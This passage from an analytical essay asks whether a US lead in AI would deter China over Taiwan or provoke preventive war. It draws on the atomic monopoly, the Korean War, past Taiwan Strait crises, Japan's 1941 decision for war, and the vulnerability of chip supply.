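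Truman rejected preventive war that September, calling it a weapon of dictators. He had moral reasons and disliked the thought of using the bomb again, but there was also a military reason. A strike in 1946 would have used perhaps ten bombs against a country the Americans had few maps of, and the Soviet army could have taken Western Europe in reply. In April 1950 the policy paper NSC 68 considered and rejected a surprise attack, partly because the planners did not think it would make the Kremlin surrender.

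So the United States never quite had both a monopoly and enough bombs to exploit it. It had too few while it was the only country with the bomb, and by 1950, when it had about 300, the Soviet Union had begun to build its own. US officials also felt little urgency because they wrongly believed the Soviet Union was still several years from a bomb.

The history of the atomic monopoly supports only part of the advocates' sixth premise, that Washington would use a decisive lead with restraint and offer terms Beijing could believe. The United States held back while it was dominant, but four years of restraint did not reassure Stalin. After the 1949 Soviet test, he remarked that if the Soviet bomb had come a year or so later, the Americans might have "tested" theirs on his country. As far as anyone can tell, he was wrong about Truman's intentions.

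### China enters the Korean War

North Korea invaded the South in June 1950 with Stalin's approval. In September 1949 Stalin had refused to support an attack, but he changed his mind four months later, after the Soviet atomic test and the communist victory in China. Holloway thinks the Chinese revolution mattered more than the test. He doubts that the US monopoly had held Stalin back, because the Soviet Union had only enough plutonium for about three bombs by the end of 1949.

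American forces drove the North Koreans back and in October crossed into the North. China then had to decide whether to fight a country with 299 atomic bombs and at least ten times China's income per person. The Chinese marshal Lin Biao believed that American divisions had 10 to 20 times the firepower of his own. He opposed the war and warned that the Americans might use atomic bombs on China. Kulacki reports that fear of the bomb contributed to psychological problems that disabled about a tenth of the Chinese soldiers waiting at the border.

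Mao hesitated for more than two weeks. He halted the operation on 12 October when Stalin withdrew a promise of air support in Korea, and resumed it the next day on the understanding that Soviet aircraft would at least protect Chinese cities. Chinese troops began crossing the border on 19 October and launched a massive attack on American forces on 25 November. Five days later, Truman suggested to reporters that he might use the bomb. The Chinese kept advancing, and by mid-December they had pushed the Americans back to the old border.

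Kulacki takes China's entry into the Korean War as convincing evidence that nuclear deterrence failed. In *China versus the United States*, Avey accepts that the bomb did not keep China out, but finds that it shaped how China fought. Mao called his troops "volunteers" to avoid a declared war, tried at first to fight only South Korean units, and kept the fighting inside Korea. The two accounts are compatible, and together they describe something like what happened in Berlin two years earlier, though Korea was far bloodier.

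Mao fought because he expected American troops on the Chinese border to be a constant menace, close to China's main industrial region. Like Stalin in 1948, he saw holding off as a loss. The case is not a clean test of the US monopoly, because Mao's Soviet ally had already tested a bomb, and some Chinese leaders argued that this would deter the Americans. But Soviet nuclear forces were tiny, and Stalin had just shown how unreliable he could be.

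Truman did not use the bomb in Korea. Studies found few good targets for it, because Chinese troops were dispersed and often close to American ones. Bombing China itself would have widened the war, and America's allies were strongly opposed. China responded to American nuclear threats by deciding in 1955 to build its own bomb. It was more careful in the crises over Taiwan's offshore islands later that decade, but it had already shown in Korea that it would fight a vastly stronger country over something it considered vital.

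### How close is the comparison with AI?

The bomb was much easier to see than an AI lead would be. The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what it did, so Stalin needed spies only to learn how many the US had. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in Kreps and colleagues that nuclear technology has distinct, observable facilities, while military and civilian AI often look the same. If the bomb had only a limited effect on Soviet policy even though everyone understood it, an AI lead that Beijing has to infer from company announcements may have less.

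The monopoly also lasted about 49 months, two to four times as long as the 12 to 24 month lead that Anthropic hopes for. Advocates can fairly answer that a short lead is worth more if AI speeds up military progress, and that the United States would not have to wait four years for a useful arsenal. But governments would not speed up as much. After Hiroshima, the United States took ten months to present an offer and another six to get a vote on it. An AI lead could peak and start to shrink while diplomats were still arguing about inspections.

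China might find it harder or easier to catch up in AI than Stalin did with the bomb. It might be harder because a country that can reliably retaliate with nuclear weapons gains little from having more of them, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more AI would stop being useful. China might therefore match today's best American system and still be behind. It might be easier because a stolen AI model could run as soon as China had enough chips, while Stalin needed uranium mines, reactors and four years of enormous effort even with stolen designs.

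The advocates' strongest reply is that AI superiority would be more usable than atomic bombs. Truman's threats were hard to believe because carrying them out would have meant killing huge numbers of civilians and perhaps starting a world war. Missiles that found and sank an invasion fleet would do neither. Aschenbrenner expects that the country leading in AI could destroy a rival's forces without heavy losses, and a president would need far less nerve to do that than to bomb a city.

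Events in 1950 give this reply some support. When the Korean War began, Truman sent the US Seventh Fleet into the Taiwan Strait, where China had been preparing to invade the island. China had no navy that could get past the fleet, and it did not try. A few months later it attacked American troops in Korea, where it could march to the battlefield and fight in the hills. The United States had atomic bombs both times. China held back from Taiwan partly because it felt less threatened there, but also because American ships could stop a crossing.

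But usable weapons would also make it harder for the United States to convince China that it won't attack. Stalin was fairly confident that the United States would not suddenly attack him, partly because he knew that a few dozen bombs could not win a war. If AI let the United States win quickly and with few losses, Chinese leaders would lose that source of confidence. They would have to rely on American promises, which Stalin did not believe even when the United States was too weak to break them.

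## How has Beijing responded to US superiority in past Taiwan crises?

China has used force in three Taiwan crises that drew in the United States, in 1954–55, 1958 and 1995–96. It was much weaker than the United States each time, and its leaders chose limited targets and avoided fighting American forces. After two of the crises, they worked for years to remove the weakness that had restrained them. An AI lead might likewise make China cautious at first and give it a strong reason to catch up.

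### The offshore islands, 1954–55 and 1958

After 1949 the Nationalists kept garrisons on several small islands near the mainland, including Kinmen, Matsu and the Dachens. The PLA began shelling Kinmen in September 1954, and in January 1955 it captured Yijiangshan, an islet near the Dachens. The United States then had about 2,000 nuclear weapons and China had none. Washington signed a defence treaty with Taipei, and in March President Eisenhower said publicly that he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons against military targets. In April China's premier, Zhou Enlai, offered talks, and the shelling soon stopped. By then the Nationalists had abandoned the Dachens with the US Navy's help, so Beijing had gained them too.

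In August 1958 the PLA fired tens of thousands of shells at Kinmen in a single day and tried to cut off the garrison's supplies. American warships escorted the supply convoys most of the way to the beach. Mao ordered his gunners to fire only at the Nationalist ships, and not to shoot back without permission if the Americans fired on them. In October Beijing announced that it would shell the island only on odd-numbered days, which it did until 1979.

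Mao's orders are good evidence that he feared a war with the United States. China's limited gains are weaker evidence of that fear, because he may not have wanted much more. Some historians think he started the 1958 crisis partly to rally the country behind his economic plans. He also came to see Kinmen in Nationalist hands as a useful link between Taiwan and the mainland.

The 1958 crisis was also an early test of a technological lead. Nationalist pilots shot down several Chinese fighters with the Sidewinder, a new American missile that homed in on a jet's hot exhaust. By most accounts, one Sidewinder lodged in a Chinese aircraft without exploding, and China passed it to Soviet engineers. The Soviet Union had a copy in service within about three years.

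China's decision to build its own bomb also dates from the first crisis. Its leaders took it three days before the landing on Yijiangshan.

### Missiles and carriers, 1995–96

By the 1990s Taiwan was becoming a democracy, and its president, Lee Teng-hui, wanted it to have a larger international role. In 1994 an institute funded by his party hired a Washington lobbying firm for $4.5 million, and the firm campaigned for Lee to speak at Cornell University, where he had studied. The US secretary of state told Beijing in April 1995 that a visa for Lee would be inconsistent with America's unofficial relations with Taiwan. The next month the Senate voted 97 to 1 for the visit, and President Clinton gave in and allowed it.

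*The 1995–96 Taiwan Strait Confrontation* (Ross, 2000) explains that Chinese leaders saw the visa as the latest in a series of American steps towards supporting Taiwan's independence. Washington had sold Taiwan 150 F-16 fighters in 1992 and upgraded its official contacts in 1994. Beijing wanted to reverse that trend and to frighten Lee and Taiwan's voters away from independence.

*Averting Escalation and Avoiding War* (Gunness and Saunders, 2022) reports that the PLA gave China's leaders several military options and a frank account of its own weaknesses. A war would bring heavy losses and would probably fail. The leaders chose missile tests, which were not the most aggressive option. In July 1995 the PLA fired six DF-15 ballistic missiles into the sea, at least 130 kilometres from Taiwan. In August it held a live-fire exercise with at least 59 ships, and in November it rehearsed a landing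 with 17,000 troops, shortly before Taiwan elected a new legislature. Lee's party kept its majority by only two seats, which Beijing took as a success.

American officials said little in public during these months. They thought their own broken promise had helped cause the trouble, and they wanted Taiwan to learn that provoking China had consequences. Beijing took their silence as a sign that Washington had missed the message, so it prepared something more alarming for Taiwan's first direct presidential election on 23 March 1996.

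The PLA gathered about 150,000 troops opposite Taiwan. On 8 March 1996, it fired three missiles into the sea near the island's two main ports. One target area was only about 30 kilometres from Keelung, in the north. William Perry, the US secretary of defense, then warned a senior Chinese diplomat in Washington that an attack on Taiwan would have "grave consequences". China still announced more exercises and fired a fourth missile on 13 March.

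Perry wanted to send an aircraft carrier through the strait. Other officials thought this too provocative, and America's top general preferred to keep the carriers farther from China's coastal weapons. They settled on sending two carrier battle groups, each a carrier with its escorts, to waters near Taiwan. The *Independence* was stationed east of the island with more than 100 journalists on board. The *Nimitz* left the Persian Gulf with orders to sail slowly, and Chinese leaders knew its pace was deliberately slow. It got no closer than the seas near the Philippines.

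American and Taiwanese officials also met secretly in New York on 11 March, and Taiwan agreed to put off its own exercises. Bad weather cut short the last Chinese landing drill. Lee won the election with 54 per cent of the vote, the Chinese forces went back to their bases, and the crisis ended.

### What did the carriers deter?

China was probably not planning to attack Taiwan in 1996, so the evidence that the two US carriers prevented an attack is poor. Americans nonetheless often remember the carriers as having made China back down.

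Ross interviewed officials and policy analysts in both countries and concluded that Beijing was trying to coerce and send a signal, while Washington was defending its reputation. Before the carriers sailed, Perry had said that China could not invade Taiwan and that attacking it would be "a dumb thing" to do. After the first March launches, Chinese diplomats told Washington that China did not intend to attack. US intelligence agencies agreed that China was making a show of force. Gunness and Saunders found one dissenter, an intelligence officer responsible for warning, who thought China might try to close Taiwan's ports. Taiwan, which had two sources inside the PLA's logistics department, reached the same general judgement, but its officers worried much more than the Americans that China might seize a small outlying island.

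The American carriers may have deterred China from firing missiles over Taiwan. China had declared a target area east of the island, which missiles from the mainland would have crossed Taiwan to reach, but it never fired any into it. Ross thinks Chinese leaders either had already made their point or had become more cautious after the American deployment, and he doesn't claim to know which.

The carriers had a clearer effect on Beijing's expectations. Before March 1996, many PLA officers believed that the United States would not risk a war for Taiwan. A senior Chinese official had told an American that Washington would stay out "because you value Los Angeles more than you value Taipei". Ross found that after the carriers were deployed, Chinese policymakers assumed that the United States would almost certainly fight, even if Taiwan had started the crisis by declaring independence. In the formula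 from the wargame section, the carriers raised q, the chance that the United States would intervene, but barely changed China's chance of winning a war, which was already close to zero.

The 1996 crisis supports only part of the case for an AI lead. Washington used an advantage that everyone already knew about to show that it cared about Taiwan. A better AI model would not show that unless the United States also put forces at risk.

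American superiority also did not stop China from getting some of what it wanted. In Shanghai in June 1998, Clinton became the first American president to say publicly that the United States did not support independence for Taiwan. Presidents had previously given such assurances in private. China aroused more suspicion in Washington and more resentment in Taiwan in the process, but Ross found that its leaders thought the result worthwhile.

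### What China built afterwards

The deployment humiliated many Chinese officials, some of them because Beijing had already promised not to attack. It also left the PLA looking for a way to stop American carriers from coming near Taiwan again, and China turned partly to Russian weapons. In 1996 it began negotiating for Sovremenny destroyers, whose supersonic missiles the Soviet navy had developed to attack American ships, and it received the first around the end of 1999. It also bought ten quiet Kilo-class submarines, adding to the two it already had.

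Beijing's most original response was the DF-21D, a ballistic missile designed to hit an aircraft carrier about 1,500 kilometres away. American commanders thought it was ready for use by 2010. A carrier's fighters can fly perhaps 1,000 kilometres and back without refuelling, so a carrier outside the missile's range could do little over the strait without tanker aircraft.

To use this missile, the PLA first has to find the carrier with satellites or long-range radar and send its position to the launcher. The missile then takes about 12 minutes to arrive. A carrier at full speed can move 11 kilometres in that time, so the missile has to find it again on the way down. China has not shown publicly that it can do this against a ship that is jamming its sensors and using decoys. But an American admiral would have to take the risk seriously, and this might be enough to keep the carrier away. Holmes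 describes such weapons as a form of signalling, which can discourage American intervention without China firing them.

| | Around 1996 | More recently |
|---|---|---|
| Official defence budget | 72 billion yuan | 1,780 billion yuan (2025) |
| Short-range ballistic missiles | A few dozen | About 900 (2024) |
| Medium-range ballistic missiles | Few, and nearly all nuclear | About 1,300, mostly conventional (2024) |
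| Attack submarines | About 60, nearly all based on a 1950s design | About 54, most of them modern (2024) |
| Aircraft carriers | None | Three (2025) |
| Reconnaissance satellites | Occasional flights that returned film | More than 350 (2024) |

The recent missile, submarine and satellite figures are Pentagon estimates. Short-range missiles can hit Taiwan, and medium-range ones can reach American bases in Japan.

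China may now spend more than the United States on new weapons. Long Term Strategy Group, a Washington consultancy, estimated that China spent $158 billion on military equipment in 2024, against $152 billion for the United States, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *La Chine dépense plus que les États-Unis en achats d'armements* (2026). Critics say the estimate is too high because of how it adjusts for lower Chinese prices. The United States still spent far more on its military overall in 2025, with $954 billion against China's $336 billion.

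In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taipei, China fired 11 ballistic missiles into the waters around Taiwan. Japan's defence ministry believed that four had flown over the island, a step China had avoided in 1996. The United States kept a carrier in the region but did not repeat the 1996 deployment. Washington may simply have wanted to avoid a larger crisis, but the carriers would also have faced much greater danger than in 1996.

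### How much did the 1996 crisis cause?

Gunness and Saunders write that the carrier deployment convinced Chinese leaders to plan for American intervention and to raise military budgets. Ross says that China might have bought the same weapons anyway, but that expecting to fight the United States affected the pace, quantity and quality of its purchases.

The budget figures suggest that economic growth accounts for most of the rise in China's defence spending. China's economy grew from about 7.2 trillion yuan in 1996 to about 140 trillion in 2025, before adjusting for inflation, while the official defence budget's share of it rose from about 1 per cent to about 1.3 per cent. If that share had not changed, the 2025 budget would still have been about 1.4 trillion yuan, nearly four-fifths of the actual figure. The official budget leaves out some military spending, but this would change the result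 only if the omitted spending had grown at a very different rate. Even the Pentagon's latest report called it "logical" for China's military power to grow with its economy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon’s annual report on China prioritizes ‘deterrence’ over ‘confrontation’*.

The timing also weakens the case that the crisis drove spending. The defence budget was still about 1 per cent of the economy in 1997 and reached 1.3 per cent only in 2001. In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during the Kosovo war, killing three Chinese journalists. Washington said it had used a faulty map, but few people in China believed this. Tai Ming Cheung, a specialist on the Chinese arms industry, traces a large secret weapons programme known as 995 to the leadership's reaction to the bombing. Some of the budget increase also compensated the PLA for businesses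 it had to give up after 1998.

China had already chosen the general direction of military reform before the crisis. In January 1993, after watching the Gulf War, its leaders told the PLA to prepare for "local wars" fought with high technology. They had ordered Russian fighters in 1991 and the first Kilo submarines soon afterwards. In 1994, the government approved the first project for Beidou, China's own satellite navigation system. A retired Chinese officer later claimed instead that China was persuaded to build Beidou after the PLA lost track of some of its missiles in March 1996 because the Americans had interfered with satellite navigation.

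Economic growth probably explains most of the size of China's military build-up, and the Gulf War explains much of its emphasis on technology. The 1996 crisis helps to explain why so much of the new equipment was for keeping American ships and aircraft away from Taiwan. The US bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 then made the threat seem more urgent. If the US had not sent carriers in 1996, China would still have become a major military power, though it might have taken a few years longer to develop a missile for sinking carriers.

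### How much of the disadvantage is left?

The Pentagon's December 2025 annual report said the PLA was well on its way to being able to win a "strategic decisive victory" over Taiwan by 2027, as Xi had ordered (Breaking Defense, *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable*, 2025). It also said Chinese leaders were still unsure whether the PLA could seize the island while holding off the United States (Taipei Times, 2025). The Pentagon report covered the PLA only up to the start of 2025. In March 2026, US intelligence agencies judged that China had no current plan to invade in 2027 and no fixed timetable for unification.

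China's readiness may have declined. American officials think Xi's purges have disrupted the PLA's preparations, according to Mediafax's *SUA estimează că o invazie chineză în Taiwan este puțin probabilă*. The purges have left only two active members on the seven-seat commission that commands the armed forces, and Chinese exercises in 2025 were smaller than in earlier years.

Over 30 years, China has removed much of the American advantage without gaining a reliable way to take Taiwan. It can inflict heavy losses on US forces that intervene. Clinton risked little when he sent the carriers, but the United States lost an average of 17 ships in the base scenario of the CSIS wargame. Collins and Erickson warn in *Annexation of Taiwan* (2024) that future presidents will face crises at least as severe as Eisenhower's without the overwhelming advantages that Clinton had.

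In a later article, *Navigating the Taiwan Strait*, Ross predicted that the United States could deter China from using force for decades as long as Taiwan did not declare independence. China has not invaded since, but it may only have been waiting until it was strong enough.

### Would an AI lead repeat the pattern?

Three crises are a small sample, and the 1958 crisis fits the pattern badly. For almost 40 years afterward, China did little to fix its weakness at sea. It was poor, spent a decade in the turmoil of the Cultural Revolution, and came to fear the Soviet Union more than the United States. American superiority in the strait seems to lead to a determined Chinese effort to catch up only when China can afford one and sees the United States as its main opponent. Both conditions hold today, and China's heavy spending on its own chip industry is already such an effort.

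Whether such an effort would succeed against an AI lead is much less certain. The gap in spending shows one reason. The United States spent nearly 20 times as much as China on its armed forces in 1996 and 2.8 times as much in 2025, so Chinese spending grew about 7 per cent a year faster. If both countries' spending grows at steady rates, then roughly

years to close a gap = ln(size of the gap) ÷ (China's growth rate − US growth rate)

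With a difference of 7 percentage points in growth rates, the remaining gap in spending would close in about 15 years. If AI made the American economy grow as fast as China's, the gap would never close, and if American growth were faster, it would widen. The advocates expect AI to have roughly this effect, at least while the United States has the better AI. China's recovery after 1996 depended on three decades of faster growth than America's, and an American lead in AI might end that advantage.

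China's engineers also had an unusually easy task, because the American carriers they were preparing to attack changed little in the 14 years from 1996 to 2010. For much of that period, the United States was busy with wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. If AI sped up American military research tenfold, an American weapon could be out of date before Chinese engineers had finished developing a way to counter it.

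China built missiles that cost a tiny fraction of the price of a carrier, which let it threaten the American navy without matching it. It could look for similar weak points in forces that rely on AI. Drones need radio links, satellites or some other way to find their targets, and aircraft need runways. Jammers, decoys and large numbers of ordinary missiles could be useful against these, even without the best AI. China can also fall back on nuclear weapons, or choose to blockade Taiwan rather than land troops. In late December 2025 it held live-fire exercises around Taiwan that simulated a blockade of the main ports.

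The effect of a US lead in AI probably depends on the type of lead. If it consisted of better software in familiar ships, missiles and aircraft, China could probably offset much of it within 10 or 15 years, as it did after 1996. If American AI could also jam or deceive each new Chinese weapon soon after it appeared, the methods China used after 1996 would stop working. That kind of lead would deter China better while it lasted, but Chinese leaders who thought they could never catch up would have one less reason to wait. In 1996, China's leaders could expect their country to be much stronger in 20 years, and they were right.

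## Would the approach of a lead bring war forward?

A decisive AI lead could stop an invasion of Taiwan only after American forces had deployed the technology. Before then, Beijing would see the lead coming while its chance of taking the island was still as good as it is today. Chinese leaders might decide that their chance would never be as good again. That belief could lead to a preventive war, one that a state starts because it expects to be weaker later.

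### Why a promise might not be enough

Washington could promise not to use its future strength against China, and it might be sincere. But no court could enforce the promise, and once the United States was far stronger, it could break it at little risk. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* treats this as a commitment problem, which can cause a war even if both governments agree exactly on how strong each is now and will be later.

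Under the rule from earlier sections, Beijing attacks if pV − C, the value it expects from a war, exceeds S, the value of holding off. Suppose taking Taiwan is worth 100 to Beijing, its losses from a war would be 30, and its chance of success is 45 per cent. War is then worth 15, so Beijing waits if holding off is worth 20. But if Chinese leaders came to expect an American lead that would cut the value of holding off to 5, perhaps because Taiwan could then safely declare independence, Beijing would attack even though its chance of winning had not changed. A promise that kept the value of holding off above 15 would remove the motive, provided Beijing believed it.

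Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) helps show which promises Beijing could believe. A much stronger United States would keep a bargain only if the bargain gave it at least as much as fighting would. Suppose Taiwan is also worth 100 to Washington, the lead has cut China's chance of winning to 5 per cent, and a war would bring the United States losses of 50. Fighting is then worth 45 to Washington (95 minus 50), so it could accept a settlement that left China with as much as 55. Washington might not leave China that much, but a peaceful bargain would be possible.

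Now let AI make the war cheap, so that it costs the United States only 5. Fighting is worth 90, and Washington has no reason to leave China more than 10. Beijing would do better to attack today, for 15, and no promise could change that. Roughly, the two sides cannot avoid a war if

fall in China's chance of winning × value of Taiwan > combined cost of war

The left side is 40 in both cases, while the combined cost is 80 in the first and 35 in the second. (Powell's full model also counts what each side enjoys in the meantime.) The weapons the advocates want, which would let the United States win with few losses, are the ones that would make its promises hardest to believe.

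*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) asks whether the United States could credibly commit not to "trample" its rivals after gaining a decisive advantage. If Beijing were very confident that Washington would gain such an advantage and want to trample China, making a believable commitment would be difficult and might require technical breakthroughs. If Beijing seriously doubted either point, which the paper considers more realistic, smaller measures could be enough to keep it from attacking.

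Dale Copeland's *The Origins of Major War* (2000) puts more weight on how deep and unavoidable the decline looks. His best-known case is Germany in 1914, whose generals expected Russia to complete its army reforms by about 1917 and thought an early war better than a late one. Historians still disagree about how much this fear caused the war. China has been rising for four decades, so it does not easily fit the description of a declining power. In Copeland's theory, an American AI lead would raise the risk of war if it convinced Chinese leaders that their country's rise had ended for good.

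### When would leaders choose it?

Burdette and Demelash (2025), two RAND researchers, applied this theory to AGI in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They developed a set of variables that affect the pressure to attack and used them to analyse three scenarios. Clark (2025) quotes the variables in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders. They are the nature of the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose by it, and whether conflict with the rival looks inevitable. Conflict here includes excessive demands that the rival might make once it was stronger.

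They find that an attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first country's advantage to last. This is awkward for the advocates, because these are roughly the claims Aschenbrenner makes. Beijing would have to believe something like them for a US lead to deter China, but the same belief gives China its best reason to attack before the US gains that lead. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes the same point about states in general. American politicians are also spreading the belief. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

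Aschenbrenner acknowledges this danger in a note to Situational Awareness. He writes that there will be a limited time before the leading country has pulled away for good, and that other countries will have a strong incentive to disable its data centres before it can turn superintelligence into drone swarms or missile defences. He thinks there is a real chance that the race will end during a world war. His proposed deal with China is partly meant to avoid last-ditch attacks on Western AI projects. But he would offer it once it was clear that the United States would win, which is also when Beijing would have most to fear from waiting.

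Burdette and Demelash nevertheless judge that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also think a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A plausible reason is that a state with AGI would know that the technology worked, and its new weapons might let it attack with fewer losses. The United States would be that state in the future the advocates hope for.

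Their four variables fit into an extended version of the numerical example. Beijing has a motive for preventive war if

chance the lead comes × chance a war would stop it × harm it would do > S − (pV − C)

The right side is how much better waiting is than war before accounting for AI. In the example it is 20 minus 15, or 5. The harm is 15, because the value of waiting falls from 20 to 5. For Beijing to choose war, the two chances multiplied together therefore have to exceed 5 divided by 15, or one in three. If Beijing thought a decisive lead was 50 per cent likely and a war had a 50 per cent chance of stopping it, the product would be 25 per cent, and Beijing would wait.

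The result depends heavily on China's present chance of success. At 36 per cent, the figure from the wargame section, war is worth only 6, and the two chances multiplied together would have to exceed 93 per cent. A government that doubted it could take Taiwan would therefore have to be almost certain both that the lead was coming and that a war would stop it.

The RAND analysis assumes rapid progress towards AGI and examines how governments might react. Its "low" rating is a judgement about three scenarios and can't be checked against past cases, because there has never been an AGI. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, refers to preventive attacks rather than preventive war. The change matters because an attack need not be an invasion. In Kreps and colleagues, RAND's Karl Mueller counts cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations as possible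 preventive attacks on AI development. Beijing might prefer sabotage of American AI projects to war, as Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025).

### Why Taiwan's chips matter

A war over Taiwan could hold back American progress in AI, because the US lead in computing power depends on one Taiwanese company, TSMC, which makes nearly all of the most powerful AI chips.

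China also needed Taiwan's chips, so people thought it would not risk a war that destroyed the factories. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that American export controls are weakening this "silicon shield". The less access China has to Taiwan's best chips, the less it loses if production stops. Meanwhile the United States has more to lose as it builds larger data centres.

They also think the opportunity may be closing. TSMC began making advanced chips in Arizona around the start of 2025 and has committed more than $100 billion to further factories, packaging plants and research there. Once the Arizona plants can meet American demand, an attack on Taiwan will do much less damage to American AI, so Beijing would have a reason to act before then. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick thought in August 2025 that the United States was unlikely to become meaningfully independent of Taiwan's chip industry before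 2030.

TSMC's plans suggest that it is still a long way from making most of its chips in the United States. It said in 2022 that its first two Arizona factories would together make more than 600,000 wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) a year. Its worldwide capacity was about 17 million wafers in 2024, though that includes wafers for many simpler chips. In early 2026 it expected the second factory to start production in the second half of 2027.

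Until packaging plants in the United States are working at scale, a blockade of Taiwan would also hold up AI chips made in America. An AI processor can't be used until a packaging plant has joined it to its memory chips, and in 2025 the processors made in Arizona still had to go to Taiwan for this. Amkor, a company that packages chips for others, plans to begin production at an Arizona plant in early 2028.

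A blockade might interrupt the chip supply more effectively than an invasion. Cancian's wargames suggest that cutting fuel supplies could stop Taiwan's factories within weeks or months, without a landing. China could fail to take the island and still interrupt the chip supply. If its government cared mainly about the AI race, this would make a war more likely to achieve its aim and might reduce China's losses.

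But interrupting the supply would not eliminate the lead, because American laboratories would keep the chips they already had. By the estimate given earlier, they have about 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese counterparts. If American capacity stopped growing and China's doubled every year, China would still need four years to catch up, and it would have to do so with its own chips, during or after a war.

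A forum post, *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, adds that China also depends on Taiwan for much of its computing power. In a war, the United States would presumably stop selling chips to China and crack down harder on smuggling, while keeping the Arizona factory and whatever Intel could make. The author, who is not a China specialist, is unsure which country would come out ahead. Estimates of the overall damage vary enormously. One report the post cites estimates that other firms could catch up with TSMC in 20 months, while another discussion predicts that world processor production would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years.

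The timing is also bad for a Chinese planner. Mueller does not expect AGI before the 2030s, and thinks armed forces and economies will then need more than a few years to use it widely. If he is right, the best time to cut off American chips would come before Beijing could tell whether a decisive lead was coming. By the time the lead was obvious, the United States might no longer need Taiwan's factories. On a faster timeline like Aschenbrenner's, Beijing could tell that a lead was coming while the United States still needed those factories.

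China might also threaten Taiwan to get chips rather than to deny them to the United States. According to the forum post, Beijing could blockade Taiwan or capture an outlying island to demand looser export controls. Because China is short of computing power, looser controls might help it more than ruined chip factories would.

### Japan in 1941

Japan's attack on the United States is the case that should most worry the advocates. Japan attacked even though the United States made more than ten times as much steel and many Japanese leaders knew they would probably lose a long war.

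Japan had been fighting in China since 1937. When it moved troops into southern Indochina in July 1941, the United States froze its assets, and American officials then used the freeze to stop it from buying American oil. Japan had bought about 80 per cent of its oil from the United States. The naval chief told the emperor that Japan's reserves would last two years, or 18 months in a war. The Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia, had plenty of oil, but Japanese planners did not think they could seize it safely while American forces held the Philippines and Hawaii.

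American rearmament gave Japan's leaders a second deadline. In July 1940 Congress voted to enlarge the navy by about 70 per cent. The Japanese navy estimated that its fleet would have around 70 per cent of American strength at the end of 1941, 50 per cent in 1943 and 30 per cent in 1944. The American build-up was supposed to make war hopeless for Japan, and by 1944 it more or less had, but in 1941 it gave Japan a reason to go to war before the gap widened.

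Japanese leaders had accurate warnings, including a government institute's simulation that summer, which concluded that Japan would lose a war with the United States. But the peaceful alternative looked intolerable to them. In November Washington demanded that Japan withdraw from China and Indochina. Prime Minister Tojo had already told the emperor's council that Japan would become a third-class nation within two or three years if it did nothing. The leaders thought Japan had more resolve than the United States, so they hoped early victories would persuade the Americans to settle.

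Scott Sagan argued in *The Origins of the Pacific War* (1988) that Japan's decision to attack the United States in 1941 was less irrational than it seems, because Japan was choosing between likely defeat and certain decline. Under the rule in the example, Japan's chance of winning (p) was low and its losses from war (C) would be enormous, but the value of not fighting (S) had fallen even further. Japan attacked the Pacific Fleet at Hawaii, where Roosevelt had kept it in 1940 as a deterrent.

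Some of this resembles China's position. Washington is restricting its supply of advanced chips, which are vital to AI, the main source of those chips is nearby Taiwan, and American leaders openly predict that their advantage will grow. In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), Copeland argues that a state's expectations about future trade matter more than its present trade. A peaceful country that depends on imports may become dangerous when it expects to lose them.

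The differences between China today and Japan in 1941 mostly make war less likely. Oil is used up when it is burned, but a data centre can use the same chips for years, and China makes more of its own chips each year. Japan could pump oil from the fields it captured, but China probably could not run TSMC's factories after a war, because they rely on foreign machines and on engineers who might flee or refuse to help. Washington is not asking China to give up territory that its army is fighting for, as it asked Japan to. China also has nuclear weapons, so it need not fear being conquered as Japan eventually was.

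In his chapter in Kreps and colleagues, Fearon uses this last point against the idea of a preventive war over AGI. He argues that if AGI can't remove a country's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, getting it first does not give a large enough military advantage to justify panic or extreme measures. That should reassure Beijing about its survival, but less so about Taiwan, since Washington could use AI to help keep the island out of China's hands permanently without threatening the mainland.

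### Reasons for Beijing to wait

Great powers have often considered preventive war and usually decided against it. The United States did not attack the Soviet bomb programme in the 1940s. In 1963 and 1964 American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites and asked Moscow whether it would help. President Johnson decided not to attack, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. In 1969 Soviet officials discussed a similar strike on China but did not carry it out.

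The exceptions have mostly been attacks on much weaker countries, such as Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in 2025. Those countries had few ways to do comparable damage in return. China would be attacking an island that the world's strongest military power might defend.

Taylor Fravel's *Power Shifts and Escalation* (2007) examined 23 territorial disputes involving China since 1949. China had used force in six of them, and tended to do so when its position in the dispute was getting worse. The Taiwan crises of the 1950s and 1990s fit this pattern, but China kept its targets limited in all of them. This record suggests that if China feared a US lead in AI, it would be more likely to start another crisis than to invade immediately.

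An invasion would also need weeks of visible preparation. The United States could use the warning to disperse its aircraft, send more missiles and perhaps put troops on alert in Japan. China's chance of success would then be lower on the day of the landing than when its leaders decided to invade. If they decided to attack mainly because they expected that chance to fall soon, preparations that made it fall sooner would be self-defeating. A blockade or a missile attack would need less preparation, which is another reason to expect one of those first.

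Beijing's doubts about a US lead matter as much as its doubts about a war. As an earlier section explained, many people in Beijing may not expect AGI soon. Mueller adds that China might be content to let American companies get there first, then copy their work and put it to use faster. Under that strategy, an attack would damage the laboratories China was learning from. Chinese leaders might also wonder whether the US government could control AGI built by a private American company. Any of these beliefs would make a decisive lead seem less likely or less harmful to Beijing, and so weaken its motive to attack.

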